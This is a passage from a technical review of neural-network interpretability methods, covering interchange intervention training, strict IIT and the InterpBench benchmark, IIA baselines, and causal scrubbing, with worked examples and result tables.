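Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the black box, so that the explanations describe the model that makes the decisions. The proxies predicted ratings about as well as the black boxes, with F1 scores within 0.03. The hidden-state proxies also predicted their own responses to edited reviews better than the black boxes' responses, with an error of 0.37 for RoBERTa and 0.42 for the LSTM.

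This supports the method better than explaining the original does, but the sites still don't fully separate the concepts. In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove food's influence by swapping in values from reviews that don't mention it. The correlation between food opinions and predicted ratings fell by 57.5 per cent, but the correlations for the other concepts changed too.

### Explanations written in English

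*CAuSE*, from December 2025, applies swaps to classifiers that take both an image and a text, such as a model that judges whether a meme is offensive. The goal is to explain each decision in a sentence. The counterfactual answers come from the classifier's own behaviour after a swap, just as they come from the teacher in causal distillation.

The classifier stays frozen. Its first part turns the image and text into a vector, and its last part, the head, turns the vector into a label. In the explainer, GPT-2 writes an explanation from the vector, a small network converts GPT-2's word scores into a new vector of the same size as the original, and a copy of the head predicts a label from this new vector.

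At each training step, the method swaps values in a random 20 per cent of the units in both heads, then penalises the difference between the heads' outputs. A separate penalty keeps the two heads' weights similar. GPT-2 also learns to imitate explanations written by people or, for the memes, written by GPT-4o and checked by people.

The researchers tested whether the explainer follows changes in the classifier's decision by altering the classifier's internal vector until the label changed, then giving the altered vector to the explainer. Their score combines two measures, how often the two labels agreed and how often GPT-2 produced a usable answer. The full method had the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Compared with a version that only learned to match the classifier's ordinary outputs, it raised the score from 41.33 to 76.19 in one case and lowered it from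 45.23 to 25.06 in another. All the results come from a single random seed. The simpler version also lacked the penalty on the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of swaps.

The swaps also constrain only the two heads, and the explanation is produced before the second head. To extend the guarantee to the whole explainer, *CAuSE* relies on a lemma that GPT-2 and the conversion network together return the original vector unchanged. Even if they did, the sentence might not give the real reason for the decision, because word scores can preserve information about a vector regardless of what the words mean to a reader.

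When asked whether a photograph showed a storm, one classifier answered yes, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". The paper suggests that this may have exposed a shortcut. That is possible, but checking it would require showing the classifier a colour version of the same scene.

### A simulator of blood glucose

In some fields, experts have already written a quantitative model of the system. Esponera and Cinà used one to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes after breakfast. Their target model was *simglucose*, an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for preclinical trials of insulin treatments.

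The simulator follows 13 variables, which record how much glucose or insulin is in different parts of the body. The first three equations describe digestion:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \text{meal} - k_{\max} x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = k_{\max} x_1 - k_{\mathrm{gut}} x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_3}{dt} = k_{\mathrm{gut}} x_2 - k_{\mathrm{abs}} x_3$$

Here x₁ is glucose in solid food in the stomach, x₂ is glucose in liquid form in the stomach, and x₃ is glucose in the intestine. Each k is a rate that differs between patients. Other equations describe how the glucose moves into the blood and tissues and how insulin acts on it.

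Esponera and Cinà wanted a network that predicts glucose in one step, so they compressed the simulation's time steps into a single graph. This created two loops. In one, glucose moves between blood and tissue in both directions, so the amount in each depends on the amount in the other. This works in a step-by-step simulation because each amount depends on earlier values. But in the compressed graph, each variable would have to be computed before the other, so they deleted the terms that closed the loops.

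The network had one module for each variable, connected as in the graph, so choosing the sites was straightforward. Its inputs were 20 numbers that could reasonably be measured or inferred, including glucose readings before the meal, the insulin dose and the carbohydrates eaten. The swap loss had a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss 0.25.

The researchers generated 200 virtual patients from the simulator's published distributions, using 160 for training and 40 for validation. They tested on the simulator's 30 original patients, who were also virtual. The table gives the average error in mg/dL over ten runs, with the spread in brackets. For scale, glucose levels in diabetic patients typically range from 40 to 400 mg/dL.

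| Minutes after the meal | With IIT | Standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.04 (1.67) | 12.93 (2.87) |
| 45 | 16.98 (2.31) | 17.55 (1.82) |
| 60 | 22.01 (2.85) | 23.30 (5.12) |
| 120 | 19.03 (1.57) | 19.39 (3.50) |

IIT had the lower average error at all four times, but the largest difference is 1.29 mg/dL, and every difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The researchers did not test for statistical significance. At three of the four times, IIT's results varied less between runs, which would be useful if a larger study confirmed it. When the simulator's deleted terms were restored, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

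They also reported the swap loss for each module. The losses were slightly higher for glucose in blood and tissue, where the equations are most complicated. At 30 minutes, nine of the twelve modules listed had the same average loss, 1.21, although their variables range from food in the stomach to insulin in the liver. This would happen if swapping these variables hardly changed the predicted glucose, in which case a low loss would be weak evidence that the network uses them as intended. To check this, one would need to know how much each swap changed the simulator's own answer.

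### What a wrong target model would do

Esponera and Cinà warned that IIT would impose a causal model even if it were wrong. They did not test this, but suggested that future work could deliberately introduce errors into the causal model. Some of the consequences of such errors follow from the method itself, and they depend on the kind of error.

If the target model gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs, the two losses conflict. Suppose that a patient's true glucose level is 100 and the simulator gives 140, and that the swap doesn't change the simulator's answer. With squared errors and the weights from the glucose study, the best output o for the network minimises

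$$0.25\,(o - 100)^2 + 0.75\,(o - 140)^2$$

The minimum is at 130, three quarters of the way from the right answer to the wrong one. This error is detectable, though, because the network will do badly on real patients.

If the target model is right on ordinary inputs but wrong about the steps, ordinary tests won't reveal the problem. Take the two drug models from the discussion of neural causal models, where U is a hidden state of health, X is whether the patient takes the drug, and X always equals U. Recovery, Y, equals U in model A, where the drug does nothing, and equals X in model B. Suppose the network receives U as input and X is the intermediate variable.

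| U in the base | U in the source | Y in model A after swapping X | Y in model B after swapping X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A is true but the researcher chooses B, IIT can produce a network with perfect behavioural accuracy and an IIA of 100 per cent against B. Someone who used this network to decide on treatment would expect the drug to cure every patient, when it cures none. The network's IIA against A would be only 50 per cent, but nobody would compute that number unless they already suspected that A was true.

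A third kind of error appears only in some conditions. Esponera and Cinà used the oldest of the simulator's three versions, whose predictions of dangerously low glucose did not fully match clinical trials. A later version added a component to correct this. A network trained to follow the older version could reproduce the error, and testing on typical breakfasts might never reveal it.

The deleted loops provide an unplanned test of an imperfect graph. Removing the feedback significantly changed the simulator's output, although the changes stayed within limits that Esponera and Cinà consider clinically safe. The correct answers in the main experiment also appear to come from the altered simulator. If so, the low errors in the table show agreement with that simulator, not with the original one or with real patients. Checking the graph would require patient data, which the researchers recommend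 testing on next.

This problem is less serious for an algorithm such as addition, because people can prove that the steps give the right result. Even then, making a network add the first two digits before the third doesn't show that a network trained in the ordinary way would do the same.

### Learning the structure by intervention

Self-interventional learning has no target model. It is meant to learn the structure a network already has, whereas IIT changes a network to fit a given structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a system that disables or replaces parts of a neural network and records how the network's performance changes. The system then fits a second model, called a self-model, to these records and uses it to predict the effects of untried interventions.

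To check the results, Tomaszewski built a synthetic network with a known organisation and hid that organisation from the learning system. Some components were redundant, meaning that one could take over if another failed. Disabling them one at a time can make both look unimportant, so the system also intervened on pairs.

More experiments gave better predictions. As the number of interventions on pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untried interventions fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883. These are averages over 30 runs. In a control experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each intervention was paired with the wrong result. The error was 0.0740 with the shuffled records and 0.0138 with the correct ones, so the self-model had learned more than the typical size of an effect.

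The system identified critical, redundant and replaceable components, but did not reliably identify synergistic ones. Using the self-model to choose changes to the network worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than using the recorded results directly. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, using the self-model made a network no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget.

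This method gets each answer by carrying out the intervention, so it doesn't assume that a target model is right. But the results only show how the network responds to damage. Unlike a target model, they don't specify what any component represents or what the network should output after a swap. A researcher who wants a component to hold the sum of two numbers still has to define that sum in advance.

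## Parts of the network outside the specified graph

IIT swaps activations only in the units assigned to the target model's variables. It therefore assumes that the other units, which also take part in every run, do none of the computation that the target model gives to those variables. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, found that this assumption often fails in networks trained with IIT, and they added a penalty to enforce it.

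### A network that passes every swap at its site

Gupta and colleagues describe a small network that computes 3x + 2. Only one of its three nodes has a counterpart in the target model. The network's output is correct both without swaps and after every swap at that node, but the other two nodes still affect the output.

It is easy to build a network like this. Suppose that the target model computes V = 3x and outputs V + 2. The network computes

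$$A = x, \qquad B = 2A, \qquad C = 2, \qquad \text{output} = A + B + C$$

and A is the site for V. The table shows what happens when the base is 1 and the source is 4.

| Node swapped | A | B | C | Output | Output if only A did the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A swap at A always gives the right answer, because the network recomputes B from the new value of A. The IIT loss is therefore zero, and the target model is a causal abstraction of the network. But A holds x instead of 3x, and B does most of the multiplication. A researcher who treated the alignment as a list of the parts that matter would leave B out.

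### The strictness loss

Strict IIT (SIIT) uses three losses:

- The *IIT loss* compares the network with the target model after a swap at an assigned site, as before.
- The *strictness loss* swaps a node that has no counterpart in the target model, and penalises the network if its output is no longer the correct answer for the base input.
- The *behaviour loss* is the ordinary task loss, without any swap.

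For an unassigned node U, the strictness loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(N^{\theta}, b, s, U)\Big)$$

where y_b is the correct answer for b. In the example, swapping B gives 11 when the correct answer is 5, so a squared-error loss is 36. Training could remove this loss by moving the whole multiplication into A, which gives A = 3x, B = 0 and C = 2.

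The constant C can stay, because the strictness loss penalises only changes in the output. An unassigned node may therefore contribute to the answer if its contribution is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the loss makes unassigned nodes constant only for inputs like those in training. Suppose the training inputs run from 0 to 9, and B is zero for inputs up to 9 but equals x − 9 for larger ones. No swap between training inputs would reveal this, but for x = 12 the network would output 41 instead of 38.

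Strict IIT also requires a more complete target model, one that accounts for every step that depends on the input. In the 2022 BERT experiment, only the relation between the verb phrases was assigned a site in the network, so other parts had to process the subjects and the negation. A strictness loss on those parts would have penalised BERT for computation that the task required.

### Known circuits in realistic networks

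Gupta and colleagues needed this level of completeness because they wanted to use their networks as an answer key for interpretability research. The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. A circuit is the set of these components, and the connections between them, that performs a particular task.

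Researchers have several methods for finding circuits automatically, but they can't easily check the results because nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary trained networks. Circuits worked out by hand are an imperfect substitute. A well-known one in the language model GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues found that some attention heads outside the published circuit affected the output more than some heads inside it.

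Tracr avoids the problem by compiling a program directly into the network's weights. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The resulting network follows the program by design, but it is very different from a trained network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, it never stores several features in overlapping units, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A method that works well on such a network may not work on an ordinary one.

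InterpBench uses each compiled transformer as a target model and trains a new transformer to match it. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, where the compiled one usually has one or two. InterpBench pairs each head in the target model with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and the remaining heads have no counterpart. Training produces much more natural weights than compiling does. On one task, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each network's weight distribution was from that of an ordinarily trained network, where zero means identical. The compiled network scored 6.87, and the network trained with strict IIT scored 0.16.

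The benchmark has 86 models, of which 85 follow Tracr programs, such as removing repeated tokens or checking whether each word has an odd number of letters, and one follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The main evaluation uses 16 of the Tracr models. Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 until it reached 100 per cent IIA and 100 per cent strict accuracy on validation data. Strict accuracy is the share of swaps at unassigned nodes that leave the output unchanged. Many of the 69 models they added later fall slightly short of this standard, such as one that counts how often each token occurs, which has a strict accuracy of 99.62 per cent.

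### How much the unassigned components matter

To compare IIT with strict IIT, the researchers trained a second set of models in the same way but without the strictness loss. They then measured each component's *node effect*, the share of swaps at that component after which the output is wrong for the base input. (For tasks with numerical answers, they counted a difference of at least 0.05 as a change.)

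In the IIT models, unassigned components consistently had large effects. In the strict models, the median effect of unassigned components was zero on all 16 tasks, and the largest effect was 9 per cent. On 11 of the tasks, a swap at any assigned component always changed the output.

In the task of copying the input unchanged, the effects of the assigned components ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so at least one component of the known circuit had no effect on the answer. The corresponding component of the target model must also have no effect, since the network matched that model on all the validation swaps. Even a known circuit can therefore include components that don't affect the answer on the task's inputs.

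Swaps have little effect partly because the network was trained on those same swaps. For a more independent check, Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's activations with their average over the dataset (mean ablation) or with zeros (zero ablation). The first three columns of numbers give the largest effect of any single unassigned component on eight of the tasks. The last column gives the network's accuracy with all the unassigned components mean-ablated at once.

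| Task | Swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy, all mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 9% | 9% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Count words by length | 0% | 0% | 11.3% | 96.7% |
| Detect spam | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Extract unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 10.7% | 88.9% |
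| Repeat tokens in a cascade | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 64.1% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Mean ablation of single components agrees with the swaps, but zero ablation doesn't. In the bracket task, setting an unassigned component to zero had a median effect of 75 per cent. In the spam task, zeroing the assigned components had no effect, while zeroing an unassigned one changed up to a tenth of the answers.

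Gupta and colleagues say the discrepancy may arise because the circuits are not entirely true or because zero ablation is an unreliable test, as many researchers already believe. Components that contribute a constant could explain at least some of it. In the repaired 3x + 2 network, C is always 2, so swapping its value between inputs or replacing it with its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero makes every answer wrong by 2. Consistent with this explanation, the researchers found that most unassigned components with a large effect under zero ablation had small activations that varied little. The exceptions included an MLP in the word-counting model, whose role they say is not well understood.

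### Several components at once

The last column of the table shows that replacing the output of every unassigned component with its average reduced accuracy on the 14 classification tasks from 100 per cent to about 86 per cent on average. Accuracy fell much further on the two tasks with numerical answers. These drops are harder to explain by assuming that the unassigned components have constant outputs, because replacing a constant with its average would change nothing.

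Gupta and colleagues consider such drops unsurprising because numerical answers are more sensitive to small changes than labels are, and because ablating many components at once can put a network in an unusual state. They show that the network for the fraction of "x" tokens recovers to 84.1 per cent if an error of up to 0.25 counts as correct, though that is a generous allowance for an answer between 0 and 1. I think the drops also reflect a gap in the training, because the strictness loss for these 16 models swapped only one unassigned component at a time, never several together.

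Anders and Garriga-Alonso had raised the same concern in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). They imagined two spare heads that duplicate the work of an assigned one. If a later layer can detect which copy doesn't fit the input and ignore it, swapping either head alone has no effect, and the network can keep using both. Researchers have seen similar backup behaviour in ordinary language models.

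To fix this, they include each unassigned component in the swap with a probability of 50 per cent, so that training covers many combinations. They also add the three losses together and update the weights once, whereas the original algorithm updates them separately for each loss. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models and report that the single update made training more stable. The joint ablations in the table come from models trained before these changes, so they don't show whether the wider sampling closed the gap.

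### Several circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the benchmark more realistic in another way. Each InterpBench model performs a single task, but a language model performs many, and its neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often separate the overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger number of parts, few of which are active at once. Gupta and colleagues had not tested sparse autoencoders on the InterpBench models because those models have too few features.

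The pair designed circuits for four tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing duplicate tokens, and trained several of them into one transformer to produce polysemantic neurons. The circuits used separate attention heads but shared MLPs. A token at the start of the input specified the task.

Swaps between tasks created a new problem for the target model. If a swap changes the task from removing duplicates to balancing brackets, the input may contain the letter "c", for which the bracket task has no rule. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the new task's vocabulary. The target model can then give an answer, but the answer depends partly on the random replacements.

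The two researchers ran out of time before they could check whether any neurons had become polysemantic, or train a sparse autoencoder on the models. They also foresaw that if the autoencoder didn't find the expected features, it would be hard to tell whether the problem lay in the autoencoder or in the strict IIT model.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 models then in InterpBench and concluded that some tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. Of the five tasks they considered most robust, three are among the four on which a swap at an unassigned component had a measurable effect. This overlap may be a coincidence, given so few tasks, but the cleanest results may also come partly from tasks that are too easy.

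### An answer key for circuit discovery

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time, and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that selects which components to keep, and a variant selects connections instead.

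InterpBench's known circuits made it possible to tell some methods apart. An earlier study, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, found no significant difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on components. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, and plain EAP did worst.

However, part of this ranking may reflect how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies reached 100 per cent. Once a network's scores are far from any decision boundary, a tiny change inside it hardly affects the loss. This would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on an ordinary network. Averaging gradients over several steps seems to avoid the problem, since EAP-IG did well.

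In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues reran the five methods on a different set of 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table compares the two studies. The 2024 column gives the estimated chance that ACDC scores higher than the other method, with ties counting as half. The 2026 column gives the median AUC for distinguishing connections in the known circuit from the rest.

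| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher, 2024 | Median AUC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.975 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.960 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.848 |

EAP went from last place to close behind the leaders, but the studies used different models and scoring procedures, so it isn't clear why. The order at the top also depends on the scoring. EAP-IG had the highest median when Tan and colleagues compared circuits at ten fixed sizes. A method's rank on one selection of InterpBench models is therefore weak evidence of its rank on another, let alone on a large language model.

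A method can also have a high AUC but reconstruct the circuit poorly, because the median known circuit contains only 5.7 per cent of the possible connections. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to the number of connections in the known circuit, ACDC recovered a median of 56 per cent of the true ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on 16 InterpBench models, with missed connections making up between 72 and 81 per cent of the errors for each of the three methods it tested. Some of the missed connections could be to idle components like the one in the copying task, which a method would be right to leave out.

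Other researchers have used the models to test different kinds of explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) traces 163 components in 84 of the circuits back to variables in their source programs and tests whether language-model agents can work out what each component does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses strict IIT to train networks of very different sizes, from two to six layers, to follow the same program. These uses depend even more on the assumption that the network does what its program describes.

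### Failures and duplicates in a larger benchmark

Tan and colleagues wanted to train a network to recognise circuits from labelled examples, so they needed many different circuits. They applied the InterpBench training procedure to 30 more programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs that had already been used for 59 of InterpBench's models. One program did not compile within the time limit. Of the 29 networks trained from the others, only eight reproduced their program's behaviour on new inputs.

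The networks failed at the task itself in this check, which involved no swaps. That is a more basic failure than a mismatch between a network's internal steps and its target model. The researchers don't explain the failures, and the additional programs may have been harder than those already in the benchmark. But the result shows that, despite the near-perfect scores of the published models, the procedure can't be relied on to work for a new program without tuning.

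They also found less variety in the existing benchmark than its size suggests. They examined 84 InterpBench models, leaving aside those for indirect object identification. One was defective, and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. This is partly because many of the programs differ in the function they apply to each number in a list, such as the square, sine or factorial, but a single component can compute any of these. The duplicates are still useful for testing whether an agent can tell what a component computes. They are redundant for testing whether a method can find the right components and connections, which leaves only 35 of the 84 models for that purpose.

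## Measuring whether the structure explains the behaviour

After training, a researcher wants to know whether the target model explains how the network reaches its answers. Behavioural accuracy measures the network's performance on ordinary inputs, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures its agreement with the target model when internal values are swapped between inputs. A network can score high on either measure and low on the other.

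| Behavioural accuracy | IIA | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The target model predicts the network's output under the kinds of swap tested |
| High | Low | The network does the task, but this target model doesn't describe it at these sites |
| Low | High | The network follows the target model, but the target model is wrong about the task |
| Low | Low | The network has learned neither the task nor the target model |

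The BERT model trained on augmented sentences is an example of high accuracy with low IIA.

A network can have high IIA and low accuracy if the right answers don't come from the target model. For example, a network that faithfully follows an inaccurate glucose simulator would have a high IIA but do badly on real patients. The same combination can appear when the two scores come from different data, as with the untyped pointer network's near-perfect IIA in training and near-zero accuracy on the test set.

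When task accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) are both low, the IIA is hard to interpret, because a network that gets the ordinary answer wrong will fail many swaps for that reason alone. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing swaps only between inputs that the network answers correctly.

### The score of a site that does nothing

Many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If a network is right on ordinary inputs, a site with no effect on its output will pass all of these tests, which makes their share of all tests a natural baseline for IIA. Geiger and colleagues don't report this share, so the baselines below come from counting cases in their target models.

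In the network for logical "and", swapping V₁ combines the source's first input with the base's second. The correct answer stays the same in 12 of the 16 pairs, made up of 8 where the base's second input is false and 4 where it is true and the two first inputs match. The count for V₂ is the same, so if swapping never changed the network's output, it would still pass 24 of the 32 tests, or 75 per cent. Before its IIT update the network passed 26, an IIA of 81.25 per cent, which is only two tests more than if the swaps had no effect.

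Sorting the tests by what should happen to the answer shows where the network failed:

| Correct effect of the swap | Tests | Network passes | Idle site passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| True to false | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| False to true | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The network never turned a false answer into a true one.

To derive the baseline for the pointer task, suppose that all ten digits are equally common in every position and that swaps stay within one position. The pointer selects the top-right digit with probability 0.4 and each bottom digit with probability 0.3.

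- *Pointer.* The old and new pointers select the same position with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Otherwise they select different positions, whose digits match one time in ten. The answer stays the same with probability 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.406.
- *Top-right digit.* With probability 0.6 the pointer doesn't select it, so the swap has no effect on the answer. If the pointer does select it, the old and new digits match one time in ten. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.
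- *Each bottom digit.* The same reasoning gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73.

The average over the four variables is 62.65 per cent. The real images leave out some digits in each position, but this barely changes the average. Counting only the digits that each split allows gives 63.5 per cent for the training images and 66.2 per cent for the test images.

Averaging IIA over variables can also hide a serious failure. A network with perfect sites for the three selectable digits and an idle site for the pointer would score (0.406 + 3) / 4, or 85 per cent, even though swapping the pointer would never change which digit the network selected. IIA should therefore be reported separately for each variable.

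One way to correct for the baseline B is to rescale the score so that an idle site gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - B}{1 - B}$$

On this scale the "and" network scores 0.25. The pointer baseline is also about 63 per cent for typed swaps, because a digit taken from another position is just as likely to match. With that baseline, the standard network's training IIA of 88.80 per cent becomes about 0.70 and the IIT network's 99.00 per cent becomes about 0.97, so the raw scores understate the difference between them.

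### Which pairs to draw

The choice of pairs changes both the baseline and the score. In the MQNLI training pairs, about half of the swaps were meant to change the target model's answer, so an idle site would score about 50 per cent. With the same mix, the "and" network's IIA would fall from 81.25 to 70.8 per cent with its weights unchanged, but its lead over an idle site would grow from about 6 points to 21. Published IIA figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers chose their pairs in the same way.

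A test needs some swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, because they can detect a site that carries information beyond its own variable. For example, the base (true, true) and the source (true, false) agree on the first input, so swapping V₁ between them should not change the answer. In the "and" network, this swap changed the answer from true to false because the site for V₁ also carried some information about the second input.

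The test pairs should also be new to the network. New combinations of training inputs test whether the network has memorised particular swaps, and new inputs test whether the structure extends beyond the training set. Shifted data is a harder test, and in the pointer task it exposed the untyped network's failure.

A million pairs made from 50,000 bases contain less information than a million independent pairs, because one unusual base can cause 20 failures. Researchers can account for this by treating each base and all its sources as one observation when they estimate uncertainty.

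### Swapping several variables at once

Training that swaps one variable at a time leaves joint swaps untested, and a target model can pass every one-variable swap while being wrong about what the parts do. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner et al., 2023) gives the example of a network with five hidden nodes. Each node checks whether the input lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority result.

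In the proposed target model, two nodes check only that the input is at least 5, two check only that it is at most 10, and one checks both conditions. The output is true if at least four of the five checks succeed.

The target model's IIA is 100 per cent under single swaps because changing one node never changes the answer in either model. The idle baseline also scores 100 per cent for the same reason, so the target model's perfect score provides no evidence for the proposed division of labour.

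A double swap exposes the error. When the base is 7 and the two "at least 5" nodes take their values from the input 1, only three checks in the target model still succeed, so its answer becomes false. But three of the network's five nodes still indicate that the input is in range, so its answer stays true.

With k variables there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to swap. The five variables of the ReaSCAN navigation task give 31, and training covered five of them. Testing every combination with every choice of sources soon becomes impossible as k grows. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small random sample is probably good enough, but they aren't sure how much it would miss.

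Joint swaps also tend to have lower baselines. If all four digits in the pointer task come from different sources, the new answer is unrelated to the original one, so a set of sites that has no effect on the output passes only 10 per cent of the time.

### Causal scrubbing

IIA tests what happens when a variable's value changes. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced causal scrubbing, which changes the network's internal states while keeping the variables' values the same. If the target model includes everything that matters, the network should perform as well as before.

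In the addition task, suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3). The site for the first sum can take its state from any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). The site for the third digit can use any input that ends in 3, such as (7, 7, 3). Units with no counterpart in the target model take their states from a random input. The output should still be 6.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each variable that feeds into the current one, it draws a random input that gives that variable the same value, then repeats the process for the variable's own parents. It treats every path from input to output as a separate copy, so one run can mix many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood Research's experiments.

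The score compares the network's average loss before and after these replacements. For a small transformer that judged whether brackets balance, the researchers scored the network's normal loss as 100 per cent and its loss with shuffled labels as 0 per cent. They first identified the three attention heads that pass the important information to the output, then added two more detailed claims about what those heads read. The explanation recovered 88 per cent of performance with one of these claims, 84 per cent with the other, and 72 per cent with both.

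The method itself causes this drop in score, because a more detailed target model ignores more of the network's state, which permits more replacements and so more chances to fail. A vague explanation can therefore score better than a detailed one that is closer to the truth. In the extreme case, a target model that stores the whole input at every step permits no replacements, so it always passes.

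Jenner and colleagues compared the two methods and found that each accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

| Case | IIA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Every variable in the target model stores the whole input | Rejects | Accepts, since no replacement is allowed |
| A unit outside the alignment affects the answer | Can accept, if only assigned sites are swapped | Can reject, since that unit gets a random state |
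| Errors on different inputs cancel out | Counts every error | Can accept, since it compares averages |
| The network fails only when separate paths carry different inputs | Can accept | Can reject |
| The target model has an extra step that never affects the output | Accepts | Accepts |

The network for 3x + 2 is an example of the second row. Jenner and colleagues use a broader version of interchange interventions that would catch this, because it can also swap unassigned units. They regard many of the differences between the methods as historical accidents and suggest that researchers could combine the parts in other ways. The methods also differ in running time, which can be exponential in the size of the target model for a single causal scrubbing run but is linear for an ordinary interchange intervention.

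Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. It identified the correct explanations and could measure how wrong the others were, although they found limitations. Redwood Research itself warned that the method does not always reject a false explanation. For example, a network may use a rule of thumb and have a separate part that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. If the explanation leaves out the suppressing part, scrubbing randomises that part. This can improve performance on inputs where the rule works, and the gain may hide errors elsewhere.

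Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that few people had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations really are bad.

### Sorting inputs by where the target model works

An IIA of 80 per cent might mean a target model is slightly wrong across all inputs, or that it is right about most inputs and useless for the rest. Li and colleagues' method, from May 2026, can distinguish these cases.

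They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions match the target model for every variable. They draw a graph with a point for each input and a line joining each consistent pair. A group of inputs that are nearly all joined to one another is a region where the target model works. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so they use a greedy search that accepts groups with at least 98 per cent of the possible lines. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the division isn't an accident of the sample.

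The clearest result comes from GPT-2 small, trained to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where the first three variables are true or false with equal probability. One site had an IIA of about 78 per cent for the final answer o₅. An idle site would score 53 per cent, so the site had some effect on the answer, but it was not clear what it held. The grouping separated inputs where o₁ ∧ o₂ was false from those where it was true. In the first group the answer is simply o₃, which suggests that the site holds o₃ and not the final answer. Simple counting supports this, since a site that held only o₃ would score about 81 per cent. Repeating the procedure on o₁ ∧ o₂ recovered the rest of the formula.

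In a second experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements, such as one about who filled a cup with beer, and then answered a question about one of them. In the target model, the network finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24 per cent of all pairs were consistent. The target model worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. When a classifier used the network's internal features to pick the inputs where the target model should work, IIA on those inputs was 98 per cent.

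However, IIA within a group needs a baseline, just as IIA on the full dataset does. In the third experiment, Li and colleagues studied a site in Llama-3.1-8B that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. If every city in a group has the same language, no swap within the group should change the answer, so a site with no effect on the answer would score 100 per cent. I therefore don't think the high scores are evidence that the site represents language, even for English and Spanish. The same problem affects the second group in the logic task, where o₁ ∧ o₂ is true and so the answer is always true.

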